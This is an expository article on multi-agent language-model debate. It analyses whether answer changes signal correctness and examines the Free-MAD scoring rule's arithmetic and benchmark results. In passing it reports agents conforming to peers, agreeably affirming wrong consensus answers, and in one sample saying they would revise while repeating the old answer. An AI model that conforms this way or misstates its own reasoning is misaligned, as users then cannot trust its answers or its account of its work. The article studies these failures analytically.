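# Scoring answer changes across debate rounds as evidence of correctness: assumptions and failure cases

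## What is inferred when an agent changes its answer

In multi-agent debate, several agents (different language models or copies of the same one) answer a question, read each other's answers and answer again, for one or more rounds. The usual practice is to take a vote over the agents' final answers, ignoring who switched. In *FREE-MAD*, Cui, Fu and colleagues (2025) proposed scoring the switches, on the view that an answer an agent abandons is more likely to be wrong and an answer it newly adopts is more likely to be right. How far a change supports either conclusion depends on facts about the agents that nobody can determine from the record of switches alone.

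### One question, four agents

*Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2023), which introduced the procedure, includes a problem about a cube with a positive integer on each face. Each corner carries the product of the numbers on the three faces that meet there, and the eight products add up to 1001. The agents had to choose the sum of the six face numbers from A) 18, B) 13, C) 1001 and D) 31. The right answer is D, because the sum of the eight products equals the product of the three sums of opposite faces, 1001 factors as 7 × 11 × 13, and 7 + 11 + 13 = 31.

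In this example, four agents work on the problem, which is real, though the answers below are invented. In round 0, each agent gives its initial answer alone. Each agent then receives the other three agents' answers and reasoning and is asked for an updated answer. All four update at the same time, without seeing the others' updated answers.

| Agent | Initial answer (round 0) | Answer after one round | Kind of change |
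|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | D | B | harmful |
| 2 | B | B | none |
| 3 | B | D | corrective |
| 4 | A | B | lateral |

Three of the four agents now answer B, so a majority vote in the final round returns B, and the group gets the question wrong.

Du and colleagues hoped that debate would improve reasoning and reduce invented facts. They expected agents that read and criticised one another to settle on a better common answer than a single agent would give. On this problem, their three agents began with A, C and D and all moved to D. On a hundred grade-school mathematics problems, three copies of ChatGPT reached 85% accuracy with two rounds of debate, compared with 77% for a single agent and 81% for a majority vote without debate.

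Later comparisons have been less favourable to exchange between agents. *Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) tested groups of five agents on seven benchmarks. With a small Qwen model, a vote over the initial answers averaged 76.9%, while the best form of debate tested averaged 73.8%. With a small Llama model, the figures were 72.4% and 69.9%. *The Cost of Consensus* (2026) compares debate with agents that revise their answers in isolation. On a set of hard exam questions, the isolated agents did as well or better with all three models tested. Agents change many answers during debate, but it is not obvious that these changes are improvements on balance.

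The example uses the usual design, but there are others. Motger, Oriol and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Debate Strategies*, reviewed 141 studies and found no agreed definition of the procedure. Some versions aim at consensus, some do not require it, and some let a judge decide. The review also found that most researchers let every agent read every other agent's full response and then take a vote, and that they do this by convention, without having systematically compared the alternatives.

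### What counts as a change

An answer change is a difference between an agent's answers in two successive rounds. The earlier answer is called the abandoned answer, and the later one is called the adopted answer. A corrective change goes from a wrong answer to the right one, a harmful change goes from the right answer to a wrong one, and a lateral change goes from one wrong answer to another. In the example, Agent 3 makes a corrective change, Agent 1 makes a harmful one, and Agent 4 makes a lateral one, from 18 to 13.

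The definition has to leave the cause of the change open, because agents also change their answers when there are no peers' answers to read. In *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026) took multiple-choice questions on which five copies of GPT-4o had disagreed and asked each copy to reconsider without seeing the others' answers. About 37% of the answers changed anyway. The record of an ordinary debate is not enough to distinguish such changes from those caused by peers.

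Only corrective and harmful changes affect accuracy. The number of right agents after a round equals the number before it, plus the corrective changes, minus the harmful ones. In the cube example, three of the four agents changed their answer and the number of right agents stayed at one. Choi and colleagues prove that if an idealised agent adds its peers' answers as counts to its own prior belief, its expected belief in the right answer stays the same from round to round. In a debate among such agents, many answers could change, with corrective and harmful changes cancelling out on average. Real models need not behave like that, but the result is a reason not to assume that answer changes are progress.

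### Three conclusions that need separate support

Someone who reads a change of answer as a correction may conclude that the abandoned answer was wrong or that the adopted answer is right. The most ambitious conclusion is that an observer can use the history of changes across all agents and rounds to identify a correct minority, meaning one or more agents who hold the right answer while more agents hold a wrong one.

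Agent 4's change shows that the conclusion about the abandoned answer can be true while the conclusion about the adopted one is false. It switched from 18 to 13, and both are wrong. If a question has exactly one right answer, an agent that adopts it must have abandoned a wrong one. But switching away from a wrong answer guarantees landing on the right one only when there are two options, as on a yes-or-no question. With four options, two of the three remaining answers are also wrong. Agent 1 left the right answer for a wrong one, so both conclusions about its change are false.

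Hao and colleagues counted 960 cases in which an agent kept its answer when it reconsidered alone but switched to a peer's answer after seeing the peers' answers without their reasoning. Of these changes, 349 were corrective, 295 harmful and 316 lateral. The abandoned answer was therefore wrong in 69% of the cases, while the adopted answer was right in only 36%. A method that gave equal credit to the inference that the old answer was wrong and the inference that the new one is right would treat a fairly reliable inference and a rather unreliable one as the same.

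In the cube example, the answer changes do not help the correct minority. Two agents adopted B and one left it, one agent adopted D and one left it, and one agent left A. Tallying these changes would only add to B's existing lead in the vote.

Suppose instead that the agents begin with B, B, B and A and end with B, B, D and A. B wins the vote with two of the four votes, but the only change is one agent's switch from B to D, so an observer who trusts changes over votes will choose D. On the cube problem, D is correct, even though only one agent holds it. But the same record could occur on a question whose right answer is B, and there the observer would overturn a correct vote. The observer cannot tell these cases apart from the record alone. They must also know how often agents like these move towards right answers, and how often they do so when most of their peers hold another answer.

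### Why anyone would look for a minority

The ambitious conclusion is attractive because majority voting can fail when voters share the same mistakes. Voting works well when voters make mistakes independently, since scattered errors rarely add up to a majority for the same wrong answer. But language models have learned from similar texts by similar methods, so several of them may well make the same mistake. *Minority Sentinel* (He, Qiao and colleagues, 2026) studied debates among three models from different companies and found that when the final vote split two to one, the lone dissenter was right, and the majority therefore wrong, 25.5% of the time.

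A final-round vote also loses any right answers that agents gave earlier and then dropped. Cui and colleagues object that it ignores the earlier rounds. In the cube example, the four agents gave two answers each, but the vote counts only the four from the final round, which leaves out Agent 1's initial D.

Agent 1 may have changed its answer out of conformity, which means adopting an answer because others hold it, not because of the reasons they give. Du and colleagues noted early on that their agents were rather "agreeable", and suspected that training on human feedback had made them so. Prompts that encouraged the agents to stand by their own solutions led to longer debates and better final answers. They also reported that debates usually ended in agreement, but that agents sometimes agreed on a wrong answer and confidently affirmed it.

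*Who Convinced Whom?* (2026) reports an experiment on when agents settle on a new answer, using Qwen3.5-9B, a small model. When agents changed their answers in debate, the new answer was already fixed in 65.4% of cases before the agent had written any reasoning of its own, compared with 22.3% in solitary reflection. This is consistent with conformity but doesn't prove it, since an agent that reads a sound argument from a peer might also settle on the answer at once, and for the right reason. The experiment does count against the view that an agent reads the objections, works through the problem again in writing, and changes its answer because of what it finds.

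If agents conform, a method that looks only at the last round will miss right answers that they gave up under pressure. This is the best reason to examine the debate history. But a method that scores the history by treating abandoned answers as suspect would penalize those same right answers. If Agent 1 gave up a correct D under pressure, for example, D would lose credit.

### Evidence and reliable signs

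The claim that a change "shows" an abandoned answer to be wrong is ambiguous. It may mean that the answer has become less probable than it was before, or that it is now probably wrong. The encyclopedia article *Confirmation Theory* draws the same distinction for hypotheses in general. Evidence incrementally confirms a hypothesis when it raises the hypothesis's probability. It absolutely confirms the hypothesis when the probability given the evidence is above some threshold, which is at least one half. Incremental confirmation can occur without absolute confirmation. If a fair coin lands heads on the first of a thousand tosses, the hypothesis that it will land heads every time becomes more probable but remains almost certainly false.

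A change is evidence against an answer if it lowers the probability that the answer is right. It is a reliable sign of error if it leaves the answer more likely wrong than right. A change can meet the first condition without meeting the second. Suppose that agents give 100 initial answers to fairly easy questions, 70 of them right and 30 wrong. After reading their peers' answers, they abandon 14 of the right answers and 12 of the wrong ones. They have abandoned 40% of the wrong answers but only 20% of the right ones, so a change is evidence of error. Of the 26 abandoned answers, 46% were wrong, compared with 30% of all initial answers. But most of the abandoned answers were still right, so discarding them all would remove more right answers than wrong ones.

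On hard questions, a change of answer can seem to be stronger evidence of an initial error than it is. Suppose 30 initial answers are right and 70 are wrong, and agents again abandon 20% of the right answers and 40% of the wrong ones. They then abandon 6 right answers and 28 wrong ones, so 82% of the abandoned answers are wrong, but 70% of all the initial answers were wrong too. The cases that Hao and colleagues counted are similar, though less extreme. Among agents that had kept their answer when reconsidering alone, 55% were wrong to begin with, and among those that then switched to a peer's answer, 69% had been wrong. In those cases, switching was both evidence and a reliable sign that the initial answer was wrong, but most of the reliability came from the difficulty of the questions.

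An agent that gives up an answer easily was perhaps unsure of it, and unsure answers are presumably wrong more often than sure ones. The change is therefore a sign of doubt and only indirectly a sign of error. Du and colleagues noticed that an agent was very hard to talk out of a fact on which many copies of the model agreed, and plausibly suggested that "ease of persuasion" might serve as a measure of confidence. But a model can be unsure of a right answer and very sure of a wrong one that all its copies share.

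The distinction matters even more for the adopted answer. *Confirmation Theory* gives a second example with coins. If a fair coin lands heads on the first of two tosses, the probability of heads followed by heads rises from one quarter to one half, and so does the probability of heads followed by tails. The same evidence supports two hypotheses that cannot both be true. Similarly, if an agent's move away from B makes B less probable, A, C and D together must gain the probability B loses, and all three may become more probable. The agent's choice of D is a further fact, and its weight depends on how good such agents are at choosing a replacement. The choice may be evidence for D and still leave D less likely than not.

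A history of answer changes can be evidence that a dissenting agent is right without being strong enough to justify overturning the vote. He et al. score a method by the number of votes it corrects minus the number it spoils, so siding with the dissenter improves the score only if the dissenter is right more than half the time. In their two-to-one splits, the dissenter is right about one time in four before answer changes are considered. If a history of changes raised that chance to one in three, it would be evidence for the dissenter, but acting on it would still lose more right answers than it saved.

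## A rule that scores answer changes, and what it computes

Cui and colleagues released Free-MAD as a preprint in September 2025 and published it in July 2026 in the *Findings of the Association for Computational Linguistics*. It changes ordinary debate by prompting the agents not to follow the majority and by replacing the final-round majority vote with a scoring rule. The rule scores answers on the assumption that an answer is more likely to be wrong if an agent abandons it and more likely to be right if an agent adopts it. Cui and colleagues derived the rule's weights from a theoretical analysis of debate, not from counts of how often right and wrong agents leave their answers. They tested only one set of weights because of cost.

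### The prompt

The prompt warns each agent that some of the others may be malicious and spread wrong answers on purpose. The agent must explain its own reasoning, identify which peers have made mistakes and of what kind, check whether it has made the same mistakes, and then state whether it will revise its answer. It may not treat majority support as a reason to adopt an answer, and it must keep its own answer if it cannot tell whether the others are right. The prompt adds that the right answer may be one that no agent has given yet.

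If agents obeyed these instructions, a change of answer would mean that an agent had found an error, and it would be better evidence than a change in an ordinary debate. Cui and colleagues judge that reasoning under this prompt looks more rational, but the sample responses they print give mixed support. In one sample, the question is how many years ago a man's son was born, with ages in the hundreds of thousands of years, and the right answer is 253,218. An agent under the ordinary prompt settled on 248,911, while an agent under the new prompt kept 94,858 and remarked that a peer had the same answer. In another sample, an agent under the new prompt said it would revise its conclusion based on the others' collective reasoning, then repeated its previous answer. These samples show that an agent can keep a wrong answer under the new prompt and may still cite its peers' agreement as a reason,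 but they are too few to show how often this happens.

### How the points work

The rule keeps a running score for each answer the agents give. In round 0, each agent's initial answer earns 20 points. In each later round, the rule compares each agent's answer with its previous one. If the agent kept its answer, that answer gains another 20 points. If the agent changed its answer, the old answer loses 25 points and the new one gains 30. The rule multiplies all points from round *k* by 1/(*k* + 1), so points from the first debate round have half the weight of those from round 0, and points from the second have a third. The answer with the most points wins, and the rule breaks ties at random.

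The right answer to the cube problem is D. The four agents began with D, B, B and A and ended with B, B, D and B. Their scores are as follows.

| Step | A | B | D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four initial answers | 20 | 40 | 20 |
| Agent 1 moves from D to B | | +15 | −12.5 |
| Agent 2 keeps B | | +10 | |
| Agent 3 moves from B to D | | −12.5 | +15 |
| Agent 4 moves from A to B | −12.5 | +15 | |
| Total | 7.5 | 67.5 | 22.5 |

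When the answers B, B, B and A became B, B, D and A, Free-MAD gives B 67.5 points, A 30 and D 15. B wins, as it did in the vote, whereas the imagined observer who trusts changes over votes chose D.

After one debate round, an agent that kept its answer has given it 30 points in all, while an agent that changed has given its new answer only half as much, 15 points, and left 7.5 with the old one. A change earns the new answer more points before scaling than keeping an answer does (30 against 20), but the kept answer also received 20 points from the agent in round 0.

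The rule also gives the abandoned answer more credit than the assumption suggests. In a final-round vote, an agent contributes nothing to an answer it has left, but here the old answer keeps 7.5 points. If Agent 1 gave up the correct D under pressure, D gets less credit than if the agent had kept it, but more than in an ordinary vote.

### What the scores add up to

The formulas below, calculated from the published weights, show that the rule is much closer to a vote than its description in terms of answer changes suggests.

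Take any answer after one debate round. Each agent that held it in both rounds has given it 30 points, which is 15 for the initial vote and 15 for the final one. An agent that arrived has given it 15, for the final vote alone. An agent that departed has left it 7.5, which is 15 for the initial vote less a penalty of 7.5. Adding up over the agents gives:

score = 15 × (initial votes + final votes) − 7.5 × departures

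So the rule pools the votes of both rounds and then deducts half a vote for each agent that left.

When the agents have given only two answers between them, even the departures drop out. Suppose *N* agents choose between A and B, and A has *a* initial votes and *b* final votes. B then has *N* − *a* and *N* − *b*. The departures from A minus the departures from B must equal *a* − *b*, because every agent that leaves one answer arrives at the other. A's lead in points is therefore:

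15 × [(*a* + *b*) − (2*N* − *a* − *b*)] − 7.5 × (*a* − *b*) = 22.5*a* + 37.5*b* − 30*N*

Dividing by 7.5 shows that A wins exactly when 3*a* + 5*b* is greater than 4*N*. This is a weighted vote in which each initial vote counts 3 and each final vote counts 5. The vote totals in each round determine the winner, so it makes no difference which agents changed answers or whether two agents swapped.

It also follows that an answer held by a minority in both rounds cannot win. If *a* and *b* are both below half of *N*, then 3*a* + 5*b* is below 4*N*.

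The same holds for any number of debate rounds, as long as there are only two candidates. Let *L*ₖ be A's lead over B in votes in round *k*. If nobody changed in that round, A's lead in points would grow by 20*L*ₖ₋₁, before scaling. Each agent that moves from B to A shifts the points by 75 in A's favour: A gains 30, B loses 25, and B also misses the 20 it would have earned had the agent stayed. The same move raises A's lead in votes by two, so each vote of lead gained is worth 37.5 points. Round *k* therefore adds:

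[20*L*ₖ₋₁ + 37.5 × (*L*ₖ − *L*ₖ₋₁)] / (*k* + 1) = (37.5*L*ₖ − 17.5*L*ₖ₋₁) / (*k* + 1)

Each round's lead has a positive total weight despite the minus sign, so an early lead never counts against an answer. The weight of *L*₀ is 20 from round 0 minus 8.75 from round 1, or 11.25. The lead in a middle round *k* has the weight 37.5/(*k* + 1) − 17.5/(*k* + 2), which is positive because the first fraction is always larger than the second. The last round's lead has only a positive term. An answer that trails in every round must therefore end with fewer points. After two debate rounds, the weights for the three sets of answers are about 31%, 35% and 34%, which is almost an equal vote over all of them.

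### Where the result differs from an ordinary vote

Suppose four agents all start on A and three of them then move to B. A has four initial votes, one final vote and three departures, so it scores 15 × 5 − 7.5 × 3 = 52.5. B has three final votes, so it scores 15 × 3 = 45. A wins, although only one agent still holds it. If A is right, the rule selects the correct answer when a final-round vote would have selected B.

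But the rule picks A here, even though three agents switched from A to B and none switched from B to A. Under the rule's assumption, those switches are evidence against A and for B, but A's four initial votes outweigh them.

This is true of every such reversal with two candidates. If A has fewer than half of the final votes, it can reach the threshold only if it had more than half of the initial votes, so agents must on balance have moved away from it. When the rule overturns a final majority between two answers, it therefore restores the answer that had the initial majority.

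The assumption does affect the weight given to each round. Without special treatment of changes, an adopted answer would earn the same 20 points as a kept one and an abandoned answer would lose nothing. The discount for later rounds would then make an initial vote worth twice a final vote. Scoring the changes shifts the ratio of initial to final weight from 2:1 to 3:5. The usual final-round vote gives initial answers no weight, so in that sense it relies on answer changes more heavily than Free-MAD does.

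With four agents and two candidate answers, the choice of rule matters in few cases. The table gives the winner after one debate round. It omits mirror cases, with A and B swapped, and cases where the same answer has a majority in both rounds, since all three rules then choose that answer.

| Votes for A, initial and final | Final-round vote | Both rounds pooled equally | Free-MAD |
|---|---|---|---|
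| 4, then 2 | tie | A | A |
| 4, then 1 | B | A | A |
| 4, then 0 | B | tie | B |
| 3, then 2 | tie | A | A |
| 3, then 1 | B | tie | B |
| 3, then 0 | B | B | B |
| 2, then 2 | tie | tie | tie |
| 2, then 1 | B | B | B |
| 2, then 0 | B | B | B |

Free-MAD overturns a clear final majority in only one of these cases, where all four agents start with the same answer and three then switch to another. This is presumably rare, since agents that agree give one another little reason to change. Otherwise, Free-MAD differs from the final-round vote only by breaking some ties in favour of the answer that led at the start. It always matches the winner from pooling both rounds' votes with equal weight, and if the pooled vote is tied, it favours the later majority if there is one. This agreement with the pooled vote also holds for three agents, but not for larger groups. For example, if six agents start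 on A and five switch to B, A leads the pooled vote 7 to 5, but Free-MAD chooses B.

With three or more candidates, an answer that never had a majority can win. Suppose two of five agents hold X throughout, while the other three move from A to B. X has four votes over the two rounds and no departures, so it scores 60. B scores 45 for its three final votes. A gets 45 for its three initial votes but loses 22.5 for the departures, so it scores 22.5. X wins because the other three agents, though a majority in each round, split their votes between two wrong answers.

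The rule is most attractive here, because a group that keeps disagreeing with X but cannot settle on an alternative is perhaps less credible than its size suggests. But the penalty for leaving an answer is not needed to reach this result, since a plain count of all ten answers also puts X first, with four to three each for A and B.

If X is wrong and B is right, however, the rule overturns a correct majority, because it gives three agents who switched from one wrong answer to another the same points as three agents who corrected a mistake.

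The rule gives the least help to a correct answer that only one member of the group holds throughout. Suppose a group of three ends two to one, and the dissenter was alone with its answer in both rounds. Its answer scores 30. The other answer scores at least 30, and exactly 30 if neither of its two holders began with it. The dissenter can therefore tie at best, and it wins half of those ties by chance. Recognizing when such a dissenter is right takes information that is not in the counts, and some later methods train a classifier to look for it.

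### The tests

Cui and colleagues tested the method on eight benchmarks. Five are mathematical: two levels of GSM-Ranges, which puts very large numbers into grade-school problems; the 2024 and 2025 editions of the AIME, an American competition for strong school students; and MATH500. The other three are StrategyQA's yes-or-no questions, a set of questions on logical fallacies, and multiple-choice questions on cryptography from AICrypto. The tests used all the AIME problems and 80 questions from each of the other benchmarks. Groups of three agents answered the AIME problems, and groups of four answered the rest. Each group mixed a weak model, Qwen1.5-7B-Chat, with a much stronger one, DeepSeek-V3 for the AIME and Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct elsewhere.

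The prompt and the scoring rule are separate, so each prompt could be tested with each way of deciding. The ordinary prompt with majority voting is the original procedure of Du and colleagues, with small changes to allow for different models. Average accuracy after one debate round was as follows.

| Prompt | Scoring rule | Final-round majority vote |
|---|---|---|
| Against conformity | 64.43% | 55.73% |
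| Ordinary | 61.41% | 54.06% |

The scoring rule accounts for most of the improvement. Using scoring instead of voting raised accuracy by 8.7 percentage points under the new prompt and 7.4 under the ordinary one. The new prompt added 3.0 points with scoring and 1.7 with voting. Cui and colleagues report larger average improvements, 13.0% and 16.5%, because they calculate them relative to the accuracy of the voting methods.

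The results after two debate rounds cover six of the benchmarks and exclude AIME, which the one-round averages include. The six-point difference between the averages therefore does not show that a second round raised accuracy.

| Benchmark | New prompt, scoring | Ordinary prompt, scoring | New prompt, voting | Ordinary prompt, voting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM-Ranges, level 4 | 75.00 | 75.00 | 70.00 | 62.50 |
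| GSM-Ranges, level 6 | 66.25 | 61.25 | 58.75 | 56.25 |
| MATH500 | 65.00 | 66.25 | 53.75 | 58.75 |
| Logical fallacies | 71.25 | 71.25 | 68.75 | 70.00 |
| AICrypto | 76.25 | 72.50 | 58.75 | 63.75 |
| StrategyQA | 68.75 | 68.75 | 65.00 | 65.00 |
| Average | 70.42 | 69.17 | 62.50 | 62.71 |

Scoring did better than voting on every benchmark under both prompts, by 7.9 points on average with the new prompt and 6.5 with the ordinary one. The prompt made almost no difference to the average with voting.

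Each benchmark has 80 questions, so one question is worth 1.25 points and some of these gaps are very small. Scoring got three more questions right than voting on StrategyQA, and one or two more on logical fallacies. The preprint gives no confidence intervals. Cui and colleagues ran the tests repeatedly and reported results near the middle, which guards against a lucky run but does not show how much the runs varied. With accuracy near 65%, the standard error on one benchmark is about 5 points. Over all 480 questions, scoring got 38 more right with the new prompt and 31 more with the ordinary one. If the runs are treated as independent samples, those gains are between two and three standard errors. Chance alone is therefore unlikely to explain the overall gain, but the differences between benchmarks mean little.

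The method's designers report two limits. On MATH500, weaker models became rigid when the new prompt discouraged conformity, and failed to switch to correct reasoning. On logic and knowledge questions, scoring worked better with the ordinary prompt, which the designers explain by saying that models without the relevant knowledge switch rather randomly under the new one. The two-round results do not show this advantage for the ordinary prompt, since the two prompts tie on logical fallacies and StrategyQA, and the new one is ahead on AICrypto.

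The reason a model changes its answer matters more than the pattern of changes, because random changes undermine the scoring as well as the prompt. A model that switches at random is about as likely to leave a right answer as a wrong one, yet the rule adds and subtracts the same points as it would if the model had found an error.

### Why the improvement is hard to interpret

Scoring answer changes did better than a final-round majority vote in these groups, but the tests do not show that it did so by separating good changes from bad ones. Showing that would require the rule to beat a method that uses the same answers but ignores the changes.

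The obvious comparison is with a vote pooled over all rounds, which the preprint does not include. The arithmetic shows that with two candidate answers, groups of three or four and one debate round, such a vote would almost always agree with Free-MAD. The two could differ more often where agents give three or more different answers, as they may on open-ended mathematics problems. Even there, though, an answer loses only half a vote when an agent abandons it. A pooled vote would quite possibly have produced most of the gain.

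The preprint also lacks a comparison with a vote over the initial answers, which is common in other work. *Group Perspective Matters* (2026), which studies blind conformity in debate, includes a majority vote over the agents' initial outputs among its baselines. *Hear Both Sides* (2026), which tests ways of choosing the messages that agents pass on, reports the same majority-vote figures after one round and after two, as one would expect of a vote taken before the debate. *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) notes that plain debate often does worse than a simple majority vote despite using more compute.

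The initial vote might explain the result. In the idealised model of Choi and colleagues, the agents' expected belief in the right answer stays the same from round to round, but a rule could still do better than the final vote by bringing back the initial answers, which the agents gave before they had influenced one another. If the initial vote was better than debate in the groups that Cui and colleagues tested, as it was on average in the tests by Choi and colleagues, giving the initial answers three eighths of the weight would help. Giving them all of it might help more, and would make the debate unnecessary.

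Ties may also explain part of the gain, though probably not all of it. With four agents, final votes can split two to two, and if one of the two answers is right, a random choice succeeds half the time. Free-MAD settles such a tie whenever one answer had more initial votes. If that answer is usually right, breaking ties by initial votes would raise accuracy just as much, without scoring answer changes. But settling a two-way tie correctly instead of at random gains only half a question on average. A gain of 7.4 to 8.7 points would therefore require at least 15 to 17% of questions to end in ties that include the right answer, even if the rule settled every one correctly.

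The agents ran on different models, and the rule gives more influence to a model that seldom changes its answer, because an agent that keeps an answer gives it twice as many points as an agent that switches to it. If the stronger model also changed its answers less often, the rule would have favoured it without identifying it as the stronger one. Motger and colleagues describe weighted votes that favour some agents deliberately, based on each agent's confidence or its consistency across rounds. A comparison with the stronger model answering alone would show how much the group added. Cui and colleagues left out single-agent results for brevity, saying that earlier research had already established the advantage of debate and that they had checked it themselves.

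The abstract of the 2026 published version repeats the preprint's claims about eight benchmarks, a single round of debate and lower costs. It does not mention a pooled vote or a vote over initial answers.

### Agents that receive no messages

Cui and colleagues also tested communication failures by stopping half the agents from receiving the others' responses on four of the benchmarks. Everyone could still read what those agents wrote. The accuracy of majority-voting methods fell by up to 20%, while Free-MAD held up well and in some cases did slightly better than without the interference. Cui and colleagues suggest that the isolated agents benefited from not seeing their peers' wrong answers.

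This test covers only lost messages. The prompt includes a warning about malicious agents that spread wrong answers, but the agents in this test sent their honest responses, so the result provides little evidence about resistance to deliberate deception.

It also exposes a weakness in the credit for keeping an answer. An agent that receives nothing has only its own earlier response to go on. Cui and colleagues note that such agents generally earn the points for keeping their answers, and they count this as a strength because the interference does not disturb the scoring. But the isolated agents have not resisted any objection. After one round, an agent that keeps its answer adds 30 points to it, whether it has read three objections or none. With two of four agents isolated, half the group in effect casts its initial vote twice, and the result moves closer to a vote taken before the debate.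 The good performance may only mean that the initial answers were good.

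## When leaving an answer counts against it

An observer needs three numbers to work out how much a change tells against the answer an agent has abandoned. The base rate *p* is the share of initial answers that are right. The leaving rate *a* is the share of right agents that abandon their answer, and *b* is the same share for wrong agents. (In the arithmetic of Free-MAD, *a* and *b* stood for vote counts.)

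Take a large number of initial answers. A fraction *p* of them are right, and agents abandon a fraction *a* of those, so *pa* of all the answers are both right and abandoned. In the same way, (1 − *p*)*b* are both wrong and abandoned. Bayes' rule divides the wrong ones by the total:

chance that the abandoned answer was wrong = (1 − *p*)*b* / [(1 − *p*)*b* + *pa*]

The same result is easier to read as odds:

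odds of error after leaving = (1 − *p*)/*p* × *b*/*a*

The first factor is the odds of error before anyone changed answers, and the second, *b*/*a*, is the likelihood ratio of leaving an answer. Doctors use the same calculation to get from the odds of disease before a diagnostic test to the odds after it (Parikh, Parikh and colleagues, 2009, *Likelihood ratios*). Here, a wrong answer corresponds to the disease, and leaving an answer corresponds to a positive test.

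Abandoning an answer is evidence that it was wrong whenever wrong agents leave their answers at a higher rate (*b*) than right agents do (*a*), whatever the base rate. But the abandoned answer is probably wrong only when *b*/*a* exceeds *p*/(1 − *p*), where *p* is the share of initial answers that are right. If 90% of initial answers are right, wrong agents must leave at more than nine times the rate of right ones before an abandoned answer is more likely to be wrong than right. A high rate of leaving among wrong agents therefore doesn't show that most agents who left were wrong.

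### Hard and easy questions

The earlier examples of easy and hard questions used invented leaving rates of *a* = 0.2 and *b* = 0.4, which give leaving a likelihood ratio of 2. These rates are close to the 0.24 and 0.45 implied by Hao and colleagues' counts for agents reconsidering alone. The table extends the examples to other base rates and to agents that stay.

| Initial answers right | Chance of error before any change | If the agent leaves | If the agent stays |
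|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 70% | 82% | 64% |
| 50% | 50% | 67% | 43% |
| 70% | 30% | 46% | 24% |
| 90% | 10% | 18% | 8% |

The agents behave identically in every row, and an agent's leaving an answer always raises the chance that the answer was wrong. How high that chance gets depends on how many initial answers are right. An abandoned answer was wrong two times in three when half the initial answers are right, but only 18% of the time when 90% are. On these easier questions, there are nine right agents for every wrong one, so most of the abandoned answers were right even though a right agent is only half as likely to leave. Right and wrong answers are equally common among those abandoned at *p* = 2/3, and above that most abandoned answers are right.

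Keeping an answer can mislead in the opposite direction, because an agent that keeps its answer on the hardest questions in the table is wrong 64% of the time.

Real models fall on both sides of the line. In *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, Zhang (2026) asked models to revise their answers without seeing any peers' answers. One of the benchmarks was BoolQ, a set of 3,270 yes-or-no reading comprehension questions. Llama-3.1-70B began with 2,921 right answers and 349 wrong ones, then abandoned 159 of the right ones and 122 of the wrong ones. Its likelihood ratio of leaving was 6.4, far higher than in the invented example, and a change raised the chance that the original answer was wrong from 11% to 43%. Still, most of the answers it abandoned were right, because at that base rate the ratio would have had to exceed 8.4 for most of them to be wrong.

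Olmo-3.1-32B had a similar base rate, with 2,807 right answers and 463 wrong ones at the start. It abandoned only 40 of the right answers and 96 of the wrong ones, which gives a likelihood ratio of about 14.5, well above the threshold of 6.1. Treating a change as a sign of error would have been correct for 71% of the answers Olmo abandoned, whereas most of the answers Llama abandoned on the same questions had been right.

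Llama was the more typical of the two. Zhang found that revision lowered accuracy for 20 of the 28 models tested on BoolQ. BoolQ questions are yes-or-no, so changing a wrong answer gives the right one, and revision lowers accuracy exactly when a model abandons more right answers than wrong ones. For those 20 models, an abandoned answer was therefore more likely right than wrong, if we ignore unreadable outputs, which Zhang scored as wrong.

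### From the abandoned answer to the adopted one

Only agents that leave a wrong answer can adopt the right one. Let *c* be the share of them that do. Then:

chance that the adopted answer is right = (1 − *p*)*bc* / [(1 − *p*)*b* + *pa*]

The chance that the new answer is right is *c* times the chance that the abandoned answer was wrong, where *c* is the chance that an agent leaving a wrong answer moves to the right one. With two options, *c* is 1, so the two chances are equal. With more options, *c* is usually lower. If the agent picks blindly among the other options, *c* is 1/(*k* − 1) for *k* options, or 1/3 for four.

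If *c* is one half or less, the adopted answer can never be more likely right than wrong, however strongly the change tells against the abandoned one. Above one half, the adopted answer is probably right only when

*b*/*a* > *p* / [(1 − *p*)(2*c* − 1)]

At *c* = 0.75, for example, the likelihood ratio must be twice as high as the claim about the abandoned answer requires.

Suppose agents give 200 initial answers to four-option questions, half of them right, with the same leaving rates as before and *c* = 0.5. They replace 20 right answers with wrong ones (harmful changes), 20 wrong answers with right ones (corrective changes) and 20 wrong answers with other wrong ones (lateral changes). The abandoned answer was wrong in two thirds of the 60 changes, but the adopted answer is right in only one third, because the lateral changes abandon a wrong answer without adopting the right one. The number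 of right answers is still 100.

When one of these agents answers B, B has a one-half chance of being right, and the other three options, if equally plausible, have a one-sixth chance each. If the agent then moves to D, B and D each have a one-third chance, and the other two options share the remaining third. The move is evidence for D, since it doubles D's chance, but an observer choosing between B and D would have no reason to prefer D.

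In general, the new answer deserves more trust than the old one only when (1 − *p*)*bc* exceeds *pa*, which is also the condition for changes to raise accuracy. This can hold even when most new answers are wrong, as long as the old answers they replaced were right even less often.

The value of *c* also depends on the other agents, because an agent that changes its answer by copying a peer can reach the right answer only if one of its peers has it.

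### A score built from probabilities

With two candidate answers, A and B, a statistician would score an agent's whole sequence of answers by dividing its probability if A is right by its probability if B is right, then taking the logarithm. If A and B are equally likely at the start and the agents' sequences are independent given the truth, these scores sum to the log odds of A against B.

With *p* = 0.7, *a* = 0.2 and *b* = 0.4, the scores after one debate round, in natural logarithms, are as follows.

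| Agent's answers | Chance if A is right | Chance if B is right | Score for A |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, then A | *p*(1 − *a*) = 0.56 | (1 − *p*)(1 − *b*) = 0.18 | +1.13 |
| A, then B | *pa* = 0.14 | (1 − *p*)*b* = 0.12 | +0.15 |
| B, then A | (1 − *p*)*b* = 0.12 | *pa* = 0.14 | −0.15 |
| B, then B | (1 − *p*)(1 − *b*) = 0.18 | *p*(1 − *a*) = 0.56 | −1.13 |

An agent that moves from A to B provides nearly neutral evidence that slightly favours A. The evidence favours A whenever *pa* exceeds (1 − *p*)*b*. The agent's initial choice favoured A by 7 to 3, and its departure counts against A by 2 to 1, which leaves 7 to 6 in A's favour. An agent that stays on A counts more than seven times as much as the one that moved away.

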